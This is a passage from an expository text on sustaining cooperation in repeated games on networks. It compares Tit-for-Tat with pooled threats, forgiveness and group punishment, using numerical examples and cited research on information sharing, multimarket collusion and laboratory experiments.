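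Reciprocity of 0.2 or 0.3 therefore doesn't mean that 70 or 80 per cent of links lack mutual interest. Nor does mutual naming show that reciprocity sustains a relationship. On average, households named more than 60 per cent of their close relatives' households in the community, and relatives may help one another without expecting a return. About a quarter of the people named lived outside the community, so the reciprocity figures leave out any help exchanged with them. The survey also didn't measure how much a household would lose if one neighbour stopped helping, which depends partly on whether others could take that neighbour's place.

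## Why plentiful information weakens the threat to withhold it

A neighbour's help can be valuable but easy to replace. An agent with fifty sources of information may want all of them, yet lose very little when one stops sharing. Tit-for-Tat relies on the threat of that loss, so it can fail even when both neighbours gain from the exchange.

### Pooling noisy measurements

Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with agents who all estimate the same changing quantity, as sensors do when they track a moving target. Each period, every agent takes a measurement with a random error of variance r². The errors are independent across agents and periods, so an agent improves its estimate by averaging its own measurement with those of its neighbours. To share a measurement, an agent chooses a transmission power between 0 and 1. More power makes the measurement more likely to arrive, but reduces the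 sender's utility by the amount of power used.

If an agent receives a total of X from its neighbours, its average squared error falls from r² to roughly r²/(1 + X). The formula is exact for whole measurements and an approximation in between. The benefit is the reduction in error. With r² = 4, it is

b(X) = 4 − 4/(1 + X).

The first measurement an agent receives cuts its error by 2, the second by 0.67, the third by 0.33 and the tenth by only 0.04. The marginal benefit, meaning the gain per extra unit when an agent already has X units, is 4/(1 + X)². Sending a unit lowers the sender's payoff by 1, so sharing more raises the agents' total payoff only until X = 1, where the marginal benefit is also 1. If everyone gives and receives one unit, each agent gains 2 and loses 1, for a net payoff of 1.

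That efficient total doesn't depend on the number of neighbours. An agent with one neighbour should receive a full unit from that neighbour, while an agent with fifty could receive a fiftieth of a unit from each.

### What one neighbour can take away

Suppose an agent receives x₁, x₂, … from its neighbours, X in total, and gives them y₁, y₂, … in return. All of them follow Tit-for-Tat separately on each link. By Xu and colleagues' Tit-for-Tat condition, the same one that fails on one-way links, the agent has reason to keep giving if

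δ[b(X) − b(X − xₖ)] ≥ yₖ for every neighbour k.

The term in square brackets is the single-link threat. It covers only the benefit the agent can't get without k.

Now suppose that all the neighbours stop giving if the agent fails any one of them, which Xu and colleagues arrange by means of ratings that the neighbours can see. Call this the pooled threat. As in the donation game with ten neighbours, an agent that cheats under this threat does best to cheat everyone at once. It then enjoys b(X) once and gets nothing afterwards. If Y is the total it gives when it cooperates, cooperation is at least as good when

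[b(X) − Y] / (1 − δ) ≥ b(X), or δb(X) ≥ Y.

Pooling raises both the loss and the saving from cheating, but with concave benefits the loss grows faster.

To see why, imagine adding the neighbours' contributions one at a time. When neighbour k's contribution arrives, the agent has at most X − xₖ from the others. Because each further unit is worth less than the one before, k adds at least as much as it would if it came last, which is b(X) − b(X − xₖ). All the additions together make up b(X), so the single-link threats can sum to no more than b(X). If the Tit-for-Tat condition holds on every link, adding up the conditions gives

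Y ≤ δ × (sum of the single-link threats) ≤ δb(X).

So whatever exchange Tit-for-Tat can sustain, the pooled threat can sustain too.

Neighbours who threaten to withhold together can sustain cooperation that their separate threats cannot. Suppose an agent exchanges 0.1 with each of ten neighbours. Losing one neighbour reduces the agent's benefit from 2 to 1.895, a loss of 0.105. Ten such losses sum to 1.05, but losing all ten neighbours at once reduces the benefit by 2. At δ = 0.5 the pooled threat is worth 1 today, just enough to cover the total cost of 1. A single neighbour's threat is worth 0.053, which is less than the cost of 0.1 it would have to cover.

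### The patience that Tit-for-Tat needs

With d neighbours who each supply 1/d, losing one costs the agent 2/(2d − 1) and skipping that neighbour saves 1/d. Tit-for-Tat can therefore sustain the efficient total only if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/(2d).

The pooled threat requires 2δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.5, whatever d is. This means agents must expect to interact for at least two rounds. Tit-for-Tat requires at least 2d expected rounds, which is two for a pair with no other neighbours and a hundred for agents with fifty neighbours each.

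If δ is too low to sustain the efficient total, the agents can still exchange less. Each neighbour's contribution is worth more when the total is smaller, because everyone has less information. The last two columns show the largest equal exchange that Tit-for-Tat can sustain at δ = 0.5, and what each agent is left with.

| Neighbours | δ needed for X = 1 under Tit-for-Tat | Largest X at δ = 0.5 | Payoff per agent |
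|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

With very many neighbours, X settles at about 0.41 and the payoff at about 0.76. Agents at δ = 0.5 lose almost a quarter of the payoff they could have had, and most of that loss occurs by the time they have ten neighbours.

### How much the network loses

The required δ of 0.99 is high, but falling slightly short of it does very little harm. When each neighbour supplies a very small share, the single-link threat per unit equals the marginal benefit. Tit-for-Tat can then sustain any X that satisfies δ × 4/(1 + X)² ≥ 1, so the limit is X = 2√δ − 1. Under the pooled threat, the limit is 4δ − 1 or the efficient level of 1, whichever is lower.

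| δ | X, Tit-for-Tat | Payoff, Tit-for-Tat | X, pooled threat | Payoff, pooled threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At δ = 0.9, Tit-for-Tat loses about 0.6 per cent. The argument matters for impatient agents but is no reason to expect a network of patient ones to collapse.

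The units that Tit-for-Tat fails to sustain are the least valuable ones, because agents refuse a further unit only when its marginal benefit is below 1/δ. Producing a unit costs 1, so the network forgoes a net gain of less than 1/δ − 1 on each missing unit, or about 0.11 at δ = 0.9.

The failure also does not spread from link to link. Consider agents with ten neighbours and δ = 0.9, just short of the 0.95 they need. Each would like to drop a neighbour. Once an agent has nine neighbours and a total of 0.9, it would lose 0.117 if it lost another. After discounting, that loss is worth 0.105 today, which is more than the 0.1 the agent saves by skipping a neighbour, so it keeps the rest. If the agents drop their surplus links in matching pairs, each ends up with 0.995 instead of 1.

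The example also assumes that agents spread their exchanges evenly, but they might do better to concentrate them. One neighbour at full power can supply the whole efficient total. If the network can be divided into pairs of neighbours, each agent could exchange a full unit with its partner alone, and Tit-for-Tat would then achieve the full payoff at δ = 0.5. Spreading exchanges also increases error if low power means a low chance of receiving a whole measurement. Ten neighbours whose measurements each arrive one time in ten leave an average squared error of about 2.5, whereas one reliable neighbour leaves 2.

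This weakens the evidence from Xu and colleagues' simulation. They gave each of 100 agents the same number of neighbours and the same amount to exchange on every link, and concluded that ratings significantly outperform Tit-for-Tat. They chose equal amounts because the best Tit-for-Tat arrangement is hard to compute, so they compared ratings with an evenly spread version of Tit-for-Tat, which is not always the best one.

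Pairing off stops working when agents need more information than one neighbour can give. Suppose the measurements are much noisier, with r² = 100. The efficient total is then 9, which takes nine neighbours at full power. Losing one of them reduces an agent's benefit by 1.11, so Tit-for-Tat needs a δ of 0.9, whereas losing all nine reduces it by 90, so the pooled threat needs a δ of only 0.1. The loss of welfare under Tit-for-Tat is still modest. At δ = 0.5, it can sustain six partners per agent, which gives each agent 79.7 out of a possible 81.

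Patience helps much less when one agent serves many others. Xu and colleagues consider a star network of four agents, in which a hub is linked to three others who are not linked to each other. With r² = 4, under the efficient plan the hub sends one unit to each of the three and receives a third of a unit from each. The total payoff is 4, but the hub gives up 3 for a benefit of 2, so it would refuse. The others would then have no reason to give, and sharing would stop.

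The pooled threat can sustain a different plan, in which the hub gives less and the others give more, for a total of about 3.86 when δ is close to 1. Tit-for-Tat can't match that at any δ. However much the three outer agents send, losing one of them never lowers the hub's payoff by more than about 0.40, because the other two supply much the same information. So in equal exchanges with all three, the hub never sends any of them more than 0.40, and Tit-for-Tat's best total is about 3.23. Plentiful supply makes the hub the less interested side of every link, as in the earlier discussion of links with unequal interest.

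### Firms that meet in several markets

Economists have studied the same comparison in collusion between firms. Two firms that compete in several markets can threaten each other with a price war in all of them, and competition authorities have long worried that this makes it easier to keep prices high. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) identifies the conditions under which competing in several markets has this effect.

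Meeting in a second market does not always make it easier for firms to collude. Suppose two identical firms charge the monopoly price and split the profit. A firm that undercuts its rival takes the whole profit for one round, after which the price falls to cost and neither earns anything. Colluding is worthwhile if half the profit in every round is worth at least as much as all of it once, which requires a discount factor δ of at least 1/2. If the same firms also meet in a second, identical market, the gain from undercutting and the later loss both double, so the threshold is still 1/2. For the same reason, the number of neighbours doesn't matter when an agent's benefits simply add up.

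Spagnolo (1999), in *Essays on Managerial Incentives and Product-Market Competition*, showed that the result changes if the firms' objectives are concave, meaning that an extra unit of profit matters less the more a firm already earns. Meeting the same rival in several markets then always makes collusion easier. He gives several reasons why objectives might be concave, including capped bonuses, managers' fear of bankruptcy and the rising cost of outside finance.

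His example measures a firm's satisfaction by the logarithm of one plus its profit. If the monopoly profit in each market is 10, his formulas give these thresholds:

| Arrangement | δ needed |
|---|---|
| Collusion in two markets, different rivals | 0.38 |
| Collusion in one market only | 0.25 |
| Collusion in two markets, same rival | 0.21 |

At a δ of 0.23, two firms could therefore collude in both markets, although neither market could support collusion by itself.

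In Spagnolo's model, losing both markets at once hurts more than twice as much as losing one. Cheating in both at once is also less than twice as attractive as cheating in one, because the second windfall is worth less than the first. Only the first effect carries over to shared measurements. An agent that cheats there saves a cost, and because costs are linear in Xu and colleagues' model, the second saving is worth as much as the first.

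Spagnolo also suggests reading the result the other way round. A firm that operates in separate markets with different rivals insures itself against punishment, because it can still earn from its other markets while one rival retaliates. Extra neighbours insure an agent in the same way.

Such effects may be small in practice. Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga (2023), in *Estimating the Strategic Effect of Multi-Market Contact*, applied a model of this kind to the Israeli food sector. They found that contact across markets could raise profits and average prices by less than one percentage point.

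### When pooling adds nothing, and when it helps anyway

Pooling adds nothing when benefits are linear and links are equal. It also adds nothing when benefits are convex, but here because the agent can drop all its neighbours at once. Suppose b(X) = 2X² and the agent gives 0.1 to each of ten neighbours and receives 0.1 from each. Dropping one neighbour saves the agent 0.1 and reduces its benefit by 0.38, so a δ of 0.26 is enough to prevent that. Dropping all ten saves 1 and reduces its benefit by 2, so Tit-for-Tat needs a δ of 0.5, the same as the pooled threat.

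The same thing happens when one neighbour's information is useless without another's. For example, a single bearing on a ship places it only somewhere along a line, and a second bearing is needed to fix its position. Suppose an agent's benefit is 3 times the smaller of two neighbours' contributions, each neighbour contributes 1, and matching each contribution costs the agent 1. The agent loses the whole benefit of 3 if it loses either neighbour, so the two single-link threats sum to 6, twice the total benefit. This benefit is concave in Xu and colleagues' sense, but the step in their proof that adds up the single-link threats fails because it requires the neighbours' contributions to be substitutes, as they are when only the total matters.

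Their conclusion still holds. An agent facing Tit-for-Tat can abandon both neighbours in the same round, so Tit-for-Tat must deter that too, which here requires a δ of 2/3 under either threat. Spagnolo similarly argues that in repeated games generally, pooling helps when the payoffs are substitutes and doesn't hurt when they are complements, because players could cheat in every game at once even without pooling.

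Pooling can help even with linear benefits if the links are unequal. In the earlier example, an agent spends 1 on each of two neighbours and gets 3 back from one and 1.2 from the other. Separately, the links need a δ of at least 0.33 and 0.83. If both neighbours stop when either is cheated, the agent compares the 2 it spends with the 4.2 it gets back, so a δ of 0.48 is enough to sustain both links. Bernheim and Whinston found many similar cases, in which firms use the surplus incentive from one market to support collusion in another.

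Conlon (2005) showed in *Seemingly Unrelated Repeated Games* that separate relationships can also support each other without any agreement to punish together. In his example, A meets B or C at random each round. Each pair can cooperate at a high or medium level, and the high level gives higher payoffs but is more tempting to betray. If A's two relationships were unconnected, each would need a δ of 0.941 for the high level and 0.909 for the medium one.

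Cheating B can reduce A's payoff from C even though B and C have no wish to avenge each other. Suppose A's δ is 0.93 and A cheats B. That relationship ends, leaving A with only C. The relationship with C can't support the high level on its own, so A and C drop to the medium one. The prospect of this extra loss makes the high level sustainable in both relationships once δ exceeds 0.914. If B and C did punish A on each other's behalf, the threshold would fall to 0.889.

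The effect disappears if A can cheat both partners in the same round. Agents who exchange measurements with all their neighbours in every period can cheat them all at once, so they can't rely on the effect.

### Whether people pool their threats

*Multigame contact and cooperation* (Montez, Laferrière and colleagues, 2021) tested pooling in the laboratory. Each participant played two repeated prisoner's dilemmas side by side, either both with one partner or each with a different partner. The gain from defecting was large in one game (the hard game) and small in the other (the easy game). In theory, cooperation requires a δ of 0.52 in the hard game and 0.11 in the easy one, but a player who threatens to retaliate in both games can sustain cooperation in both with a δ of only 0.375. At δ = 0.5, having a single partner should therefore have made cooperation possible in the hard game.

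Playing both games with the same partner did not raise cooperation at any of the three values of δ tested (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9). The 436 participants did link the two games, however. At δ = 0.5, when players had cooperated in both games and then met a defection in one, those with one partner responded by defecting in both 25 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for those with two partners. Players with one partner were also more likely to overlook the defection entirely (30 against 17 per cent). Linking the games helped some pairs cooperate in both and led others to defect in both, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

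A second experiment, with 128 new participants, let players see the result of the hard game before they played the easy one. That should have strengthened the pooled threat, because a partner could retaliate within the same round. Players again linked the games, but overall cooperation still didn't rise.

*Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* reports an experiment with 316 students in the UK. Those who played two games at once cooperated less than those who played one, whether or not they had the same partner in both games. The paper's simulations of learning players had predicted more cooperation when two people play two games together.

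These results count against the idea that a larger threat automatically produces more cooperation, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of plentiful information. Both experiments involved two games with one partner, not many partners with similar things to offer, and the payoffs from the two games were added together. Montez and colleagues point out that concave preferences could hardly matter for sums as small as those in a typical experiment. A direct test would have to build the concavity into the payoffs, for example by paying participants less for each additional piece of information they receive.

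### Overlapping, relayed and unique information

The measurements in Xu and colleagues' example have independent errors, so even the fiftieth adds some information, but real sources often repeat one another. Suppose two neighbours forward the same report, which is worth 2 to an agent, and each message has a one in five chance of getting lost. The report is worth 1.6 on average with one neighbour and 1.92 with both. As a backup, the second neighbour adds 0.32, which is enough to justify keeping it if serving it reduces the agent's payoff by 0.3.

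But each neighbour is now the other's backup, so losing either one leaves a player only 0.32 worse off, and Tit-for-Tat needs a δ of about 0.94, compared with 0.31 for the pooled threat. If messages never got lost, losing one neighbour would do no harm and Tit-for-Tat would fail at every δ. That failure would matter little, because the network would not need the second copy.

Relaying has a similar effect. Xu and colleagues mention in a footnote that an agent may benefit from information its neighbours relay from further away. Suppose j stops sending its measurement to i but still sends it to k, and k passes it on. Then j's retaliation does not hurt i unless k joins in. k also gains leverage, because i now depends on k for two measurements instead of one. A network that spreads information efficiently can therefore shift leverage from the agents who produce it to those who pass it on.

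Information can also become plentiful over time. In Xu and colleagues' example, the quantity being estimated changes, so agents need new measurements in every period. Yu, van der Schaar and Sayed (2014), in *Information-Sharing over Adaptive Networks with Self-interested Agents*, study agents who keep refining their estimates of a fixed target. As those estimates improve, the agents gain less from further cooperation. With the error variance of 4 used above, averaging in a second measurement halves an agent's error from 4 to 2, but averaging in an eleventh lowers it only from 0.40 to 0.36.

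At some point the next message is no longer worth sending, and the agents should stop sharing. Yu and colleagues find that when communication takes a lot of resources, their reputation scheme, which takes the current value of information into account, serves the network better than having everyone share all the time. But a foreseeable end to sharing is a problem for Tit-for-Tat. If agents can work out when sharing will stop being worthwhile, the backward-induction argument applies, and fully rational agents may have no reason to start.

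The threat to withhold information is stronger when each neighbour has information that no one else can supply. Suppose an agent's ten neighbours each measure a different quantity, and each measurement lowers the agent's error about that quantity from 4 to 2. Losing a neighbour then lowers the agent's payoff by 2. If serving each neighbour lowers it by 1, Tit-for-Tat needs a δ of 0.5 on every link, just as it does between two agents who have no other neighbours.

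## Mistakes and retaliation that hits the wrong agent

Tit-for-Tat can fail even when both neighbours value a link and neither can easily replace the other, because a player who follows it answers an accident as they would a betrayal. Messages get lost and programs crash, so accidents will happen on any real network. Between two players, there are several easy remedies. With more neighbours, retaliation can also reach agents who did nothing wrong, which is harder to repair.

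### One mistake, and then another

When one of two cooperating Tit-for-Tat players defects by mistake, they take turns defecting until someone makes a second mistake. If the player due to defect cooperates instead, both return to cooperating. If the player due to cooperate defects instead, both keep defecting until a third mistake.

To see where this leads in the long run, follow one chain of moves. Alice's move in round 1 determines Bob's in round 2, which determines Alice's in round 3, and so on. A separate chain starts with Bob's move in round 1. If every move has a probability ε of coming out as the opposite of what the player intended, a chain of cooperation is as likely to flip to defection as a chain of defection is to flip back. The chance that a player cooperates in round n is therefore

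½[1 + (1 − 2ε)ⁿ],

which falls towards one half however small ε is. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, describe such games by the probability of moving from each outcome to each of the others. For two Tit-for-Tat players, their method makes all four outcomes equally common in the long run, so with b = 3 and c = 1 the pair averages 1 a round instead of 2.

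Rare mistakes take longer to do this damage. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance of cooperation is still 91 per cent in round 10, but it falls to 68 per cent in round 50 and 57 per cent in round 100. Patient pairs lose the most, because the long future that makes a threat effective also gives mistakes time to accumulate. At δ = 0.9 each player can expect a total of 18.3, compared with 20 if nobody made mistakes. At δ = 0.99 the totals are 133 and 200.

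This trap comes from copying every defection without fail. Other rules escape it using only a player's own records.

### How much to forgive

A player who follows generous Tit-for-Tat always cooperates after the partner cooperates, and after a defection cooperates anyway with probability q. Too much forgiveness would invite cheating, and the limit follows from the same comparison as the original threshold. Suppose Bob is generous. If Alice gives in this round, he will certainly give in the next. If she withholds, he will still give with probability q. Giving therefore costs her c now and raises her expected benefit a round later by (1 − q)b. It pays if δ(1 − q)b ≥ c, or

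q ≤ 1 − c/(δb).

As δ approaches 1, the limit approaches 1 − c/b, the value that Baek and colleagues use to define generous Tit-for-Tat. With b = 3 and c = 1, this value is 2/3. A permanent defector then receives 3 in two out of three rounds, for an average of 2 per round, the same as a steady cooperator. If Bob were any more forgiving, the defector would receive more than the cooperator.

The next table shows what forgiveness buys when 1 per cent of moves go wrong. The last column leaves mistakes out of the calculation.

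| Chance of forgiving a defection | Long-run cooperation between two such players | δ needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Tit-for-Tat) | 50% | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 0.37 |
| 1/3 | 97% | 0.50 |
| 2/3 | 99% | 1.00 |

Forgiving one defection in ten repairs most of the damage from mistakes and requires agents to be only slightly more patient. Forgiving as often as possible without making defection profitable adds little further benefit and leaves no margin of deterrence.

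With other payoffs, the two ways of cheating again set separate limits. The Axelrod documentation's *Overview of past Tournaments*, which describes strategies in a software library for such contests, gives the general formula as

q = min[1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)].

The first term deals with a player who defects once and then cooperates. With Axelrod's payoffs, this player gains 2 and then, unless forgiven, loses 3, so q can be at most 1/3. The second term deals with permanent defection and would allow q up to 1/2. The stricter limit applies, so a player can safely forgive at most one defection in three.

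### Contrition, and win–stay, lose–shift

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity with two other remedies. A player who follows contrite Tit-for-Tat and defects by mistake accepts the partner's retaliation without answering it. A player who follows win–stay, lose–shift, which Wu and Axelrod call Pavlov, repeats a move that earned T or R and changes one that earned P or S. Here is what Alice and Bob do under each rule if Bob defects by mistake in round 2, with Alice's move first (C for cooperate, D for defect):

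| Round | Tit-for-Tat | Contrite Tit-for-Tat | Win–stay, lose–shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| 2 (Bob's mistake) | C, D | C, D | C, D |
| 3 | D, C | D, C | D, D |
| 4 | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| 5 | D, C | C, C | C, C |

Wu and Axelrod found generous Tit-for-Tat highly effective among players who had not adapted to mistakes. When the other players had adapted, contrite Tit-for-Tat did even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. They judged Pavlov "not robust".

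Contrition works only if the offender knows about the offence. Suppose Bob cooperates in round 2 but his message gets lost, so Alice believes he defected and retaliates in round 3. Bob thinks he did nothing wrong, so he retaliates in round 4, which looks to Alice like a second unprovoked defection. They end up taking turns defecting, just as two ordinary Tit-for-Tat players would. Generosity is the safer remedy on a network that loses messages, since it doesn't require the players to agree on who defected first.

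Win–stay, lose–shift punishes defection more mildly, with one round of mutual defection, so the pair needs a δ of at least c/(b − c). With b = 3 and c = 1, that is 0.5 instead of 0.33, and if b is less than 2c, no δ is high enough. A player who follows this rule against a permanent defector also cooperates in every second round, because the rule is to try cooperating again after mutual defection.

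Baek and colleagues were nevertheless more favourable to win–stay, lose–shift. They simulated evolving populations whose members could use any rule based on the last round's two moves. Win–stay, lose–shift worked best when cooperating reduced a player's own payoff only slightly, but when the reduction was large, rules with some randomness could do better. These results probably differ from Wu and Axelrod's because the opponents were different. In Baek and colleagues' simulations, at most two strategies were present at any time, so a successful rule mostly met copies of itself, and win–stay, lose–shift does very well against itself. In a mixed field, it also meets players who exploit it.

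### Partners who take turns

Everything so far assumes that both players move at once. But vampire bats that share blood give on different nights, and computers on a network rarely act at the same time. When two Tit-for-Tat players alternate, each move copies the one just before it, so after a single mistaken defection both players keep defecting until the next mistake. Over a very long game they still cooperate half the time on average, but in long stretches of cooperation separated by long stretches of defection.

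Win–stay, lose–shift does worse. After one mistake, each player's moves repeat the cycle defect, defect, cooperate, so players cooperate only a third of the time until another mistake occurs. Contrite Tit-for-Tat still recovers, because the player who made the mistake doesn't answer the retaliation with more defection, and both cooperate from then on. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated alternating play with mistakes for every strategy that a machine with one or two internal states could follow. Populations settled on permanent defection, grim trigger or a cooperative mixture dominated by a strategy they named Forgiver.

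Taking turns doesn't change how much forgiveness is safe. In *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions*, Sun, Su and Wang (2025) derive the conditions under which players who remember one round can sustain full cooperation in an endless alternating game. For generous Tit-for-Tat with fixed payoffs, these conditions again limit forgiveness to 1 − c/b. The paper also cites earlier studies in which alternating and simultaneous play led to similar levels of cooperation.

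The difference appears when the players' moves change their surroundings, as when herders overgraze a pasture. In most of Sun and colleagues' simulations, cooperating has a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2 in good conditions or 1.5 in bad ones, and defection tends to make conditions worse. Populations of 50 generally cooperated less when partners took turns than when they moved at the same time. Sun and colleagues suggest that a player who moves first can defect and leave the partner to face the worse conditions. The main exception was when a defection on the latest move always brought bad conditions and recovery after renewed cooperation was not too likely. Players could adopt any rule with a one-round memory, so the drop in cooperation is not limited to Tit-for-Tat, but it seems to require a changing environment.

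### Treatment that spills over to other partners

A mistake between two Tit-for-Tat players stays on their own link as long as each player responds to each partner separately. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018), in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, studied crosstalk, in which one partner's behaviour affects how a player treats another. People may mix up who did what, or they may deliberately pass on the treatment they last received.

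In the model, each player keeps a separate memory of every neighbour's last move. At each step, two randomly chosen neighbours play one round of the donation game. With probability γ, a player instead responds to their most recent interaction, which may have been with somebody else. Reiter and colleagues placed one permanent defector in the middle of a five-by-five grid of Tit-for-Tat players, with b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.5, and cooperation died out completely. The same eventually happens among Tit-for-Tat players on any connected network and at any γ above zero.

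This happens because a Tit-for-Tat player only copies, so each move can be traced back through a trail of earlier moves. Without crosstalk, the trail stays on a single link, so only the defector's own neighbours ever copy a defection. With crosstalk, the trail can move from link to link, and it eventually reaches the defector and ends there, because the defector always defects instead of copying.

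Forgiveness limits how far retaliation spreads. When the players on the grid forgave a third of defections, only those close to the defector lost much. Less forgiveness can be enough if crosstalk is rare. Reiter and colleagues' equations cover a group of 16 players who all interact with one another, including one who always defects. At a crosstalk rate of γ = 0.1, the other 15 cooperate among themselves 60 per cent of the time if they forgive one defection in a hundred, 89 per cent if they forgive one in twenty, and 99 per cent if they forgive one in three.

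Forgiving players can still earn less than the defector. In the same group, with q = 1/3, they earn more only if γ is below 0.41. On a ring, where each player has two neighbours, the limit is 0.85 because a player's last partner and present one are often the same person. As γ rises from 0 to 0.41 in the original group, a forgiving player's average payoff falls only from 1.84 to 1.73, while the defector's rises from 1.00 to 1.73. The gap closes mainly because confused players reward the defector for someone else's cooperation.

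Without crosstalk, strict Tit-for-Tat has the largest advantage over a lone defector. As the crosstalk rate γ rises, the best level of forgiveness first rises, to stop defection from spreading. It then falls, because the spread can no longer be prevented and keeping the defector's payoff down matters more. The highest safe level of forgiveness falls as γ or the number of neighbours grows. When Reiter and colleagues let strategies evolve with b = 10, c = 1 and γ = 0.5, generous strategies appeared on a ring and a grid but not in a group where everyone met everyone else.

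Crosstalk weakens every rule of this kind, though only unforgiving ones collapse. How often people behave this way is less clear. In *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation*, participants copied their current partner's previous choice in 70 per cent of trials on average, and did so less often as their group grew. That fits the idea that people lose track of who did what. But they also cooperated more in larger groups, which the model would not predict. A program can avoid this confusion by keeping a separate record for each neighbour.

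### Cheat or punisher?

Even with good records, an agent can't tell whether a neighbour that stops giving is cheating it or punishing someone else. Suppose Carol cheats Bob, and Bob responds by no longer sharing with anyone, perhaps because he can't exclude only Carol. Alice, who shares with Bob but has no link to Carol, gets nothing from him, just as she would if he were cheating her.

If Alice's rule depends only on her own experience, she must respond the same way whether Bob is cheating her or punishing Carol. If she always retaliates, Bob suffers for punishing Carol, but if she always forgives, he can cheat her whenever he likes. She can compromise by forgiving some of the time, but with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 63 per cent, so she will still retaliate at least 37 per cent of the time when Bob was only punishing Carol. A longer memory helps only if cheats and punishers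 behave in different patterns, and a cheat has an incentive to imitate a punisher.

Tit-for-Tat avoids this ambiguity as long as each player can aim retaliation at the offender, because nobody then withholds cooperation from Alice for something Carol did. Every private rule has this problem once punishment also hits players other than the offender.

Lost messages create a similar ambiguity on a single link. In the earlier example of sensors that spread their exchanges over ten neighbours, a sensor might transmit at a tenth of full power, so that its measurement arrives only one round in ten on average. A neighbour that sees only what arrives must wait through 29 silent rounds before the chance of an honest sender producing such a run drops below 5 per cent. At δ = 0.9, a punishment 29 rounds away counts for about a twentieth of an immediate one.

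### Retaliation that can't be aimed

Sometimes one act serves all of an agent's neighbours, as when a radio broadcasts a measurement or a household clears a shared ditch. The agent then can't punish a cheat without also punishing its other neighbours, as was the case for the participants on Rand and colleagues' ring.

Suppose each player in a large ring helps both neighbours or neither, and helps only if both neighbours helped in the previous round. Bob fails to help once by mistake. In the next round, his two neighbours withhold help. In the round after that, Bob withholds, and so do the players two places away, who have never dealt with him. The withholding spreads one place further in each direction every round, and within the affected stretch every second player is withholding at any moment. A more lenient rule, under which players withhold only if both neighbours did, stops the spread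 at once. But under that rule a lone cheat is never punished, because each of his neighbours has another neighbour who is still helping.

In 1988, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed the same dilemma for groups whose members contribute to a common benefit. According to *Why People Punish Defectors* (Henrich and Boyd, 2001), such models predict that natural selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups of more than about 10 unless the members are very closely related.

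A simple version shows why size matters so much. Suppose a contribution costs the giver c and is worth b in total, shared equally among the other n − 1 members. Reciprocators contribute in the first round and afterwards only if everyone else contributed in the round before. Everybody else always defects. If each of the others is a reciprocator with probability p, reciprocating pays when

pⁿ⁻¹ ≥ c(1 − δ) / [δ(b − c)].

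For n = 2 this is the earlier condition on how confident a player must be in a single partner. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, reciprocators need to make up 6 per cent of the population when players meet in pairs, 49 per cent in groups of five, 73 per cent in groups of ten and 94 per cent in groups of fifty. The required share rises because larger groups are more likely to contain a defector, with the largest almost always containing one, and a single defector is enough to stop a group from cooperating.

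In *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'*, Takezawa called Boyd and Richerson's argument premature because it relies on members who switch abruptly between contributing and withholding. The results change significantly when members instead adjust gradually to the others' average contribution. Gradual adjustment makes a group less fragile. If each member contributes the average of what the others gave in the last round, one mistaken defection in a group of ten eventually lowers everyone's contribution by a tenth instead of ending cooperation.

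But gradual adjustment also weakens the threat, since each of the others reacts only slightly to one person's defection. Adding up all the later effects on the offender gives a threshold of

δ ≥ c(n − 1) / [b + c(n − 2)].

With b = 3 and c = 1, this is 0.33 for a pair, 0.82 for a group of ten and 0.96 for a group of fifty. Large groups can therefore sustain cooperation this way only if their members are very patient.

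The difficulty comes from the shared act and remains whatever rule the players follow. *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2016) examines a broad family of strategies and finds that, as groups grow, the range of cooperative strategies that can resist invaders shrinks relative to the range of defecting strategies that can.

*Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* (Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2014) studies a group version of win–stay, lose–shift, in which members contribute only after a round in which everybody did the same thing. After one mistake, everyone sees a mixed result and defects. Because they all defected, they all contribute in the following round. A group of any size therefore recovers in two rounds, provided that its members all see the same result. On a ring, players see different results. If Bob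 defects by mistake, his neighbours see a mixed result and defect, while players further away see only cooperation and keep contributing. Bob and his neighbours therefore never return to cooperation at the same time as the rest, and the defections spread outwards by one place a round, as they do when players simply copy their neighbours.

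## Punishment by the whole neighbourhood

Defection that spreads through a network does harm when it starts with a mistake, but it can also deter cheating. If one agent's refusal to help sets off further refusals, these may eventually reach the agent that refused first. Neighbours can also punish together more deliberately, by passing on news of a cheat or by keeping shared ratings of one another. These methods can sustain exchanges that Tit-for-Tat can't, but most of them require agents to know more, and errors or lies easily disrupt some of them.

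### A ring in which nobody can reciprocate

Suppose n agents form a ring and each can help only the next one, which lowers its own payoff by c and raises the neighbour's by b. Every link is one-way, so Tit-for-Tat gives nobody a reason to help.

Now suppose each agent stops helping for good once its own help stops. If agent 1 stops in this round, agent 2 stops one round later, agent 3 a round after that, and so on. Agent n stops n − 1 rounds after agent 1 did. Agent 1 therefore saves c in every round from now on, which is worth c/(1 − δ), and loses b in every round from the (n − 1)th onwards, which is worth δⁿ⁻¹b/(1 − δ). It does better to keep helping if

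δⁿ⁻¹ ≥ c/b.

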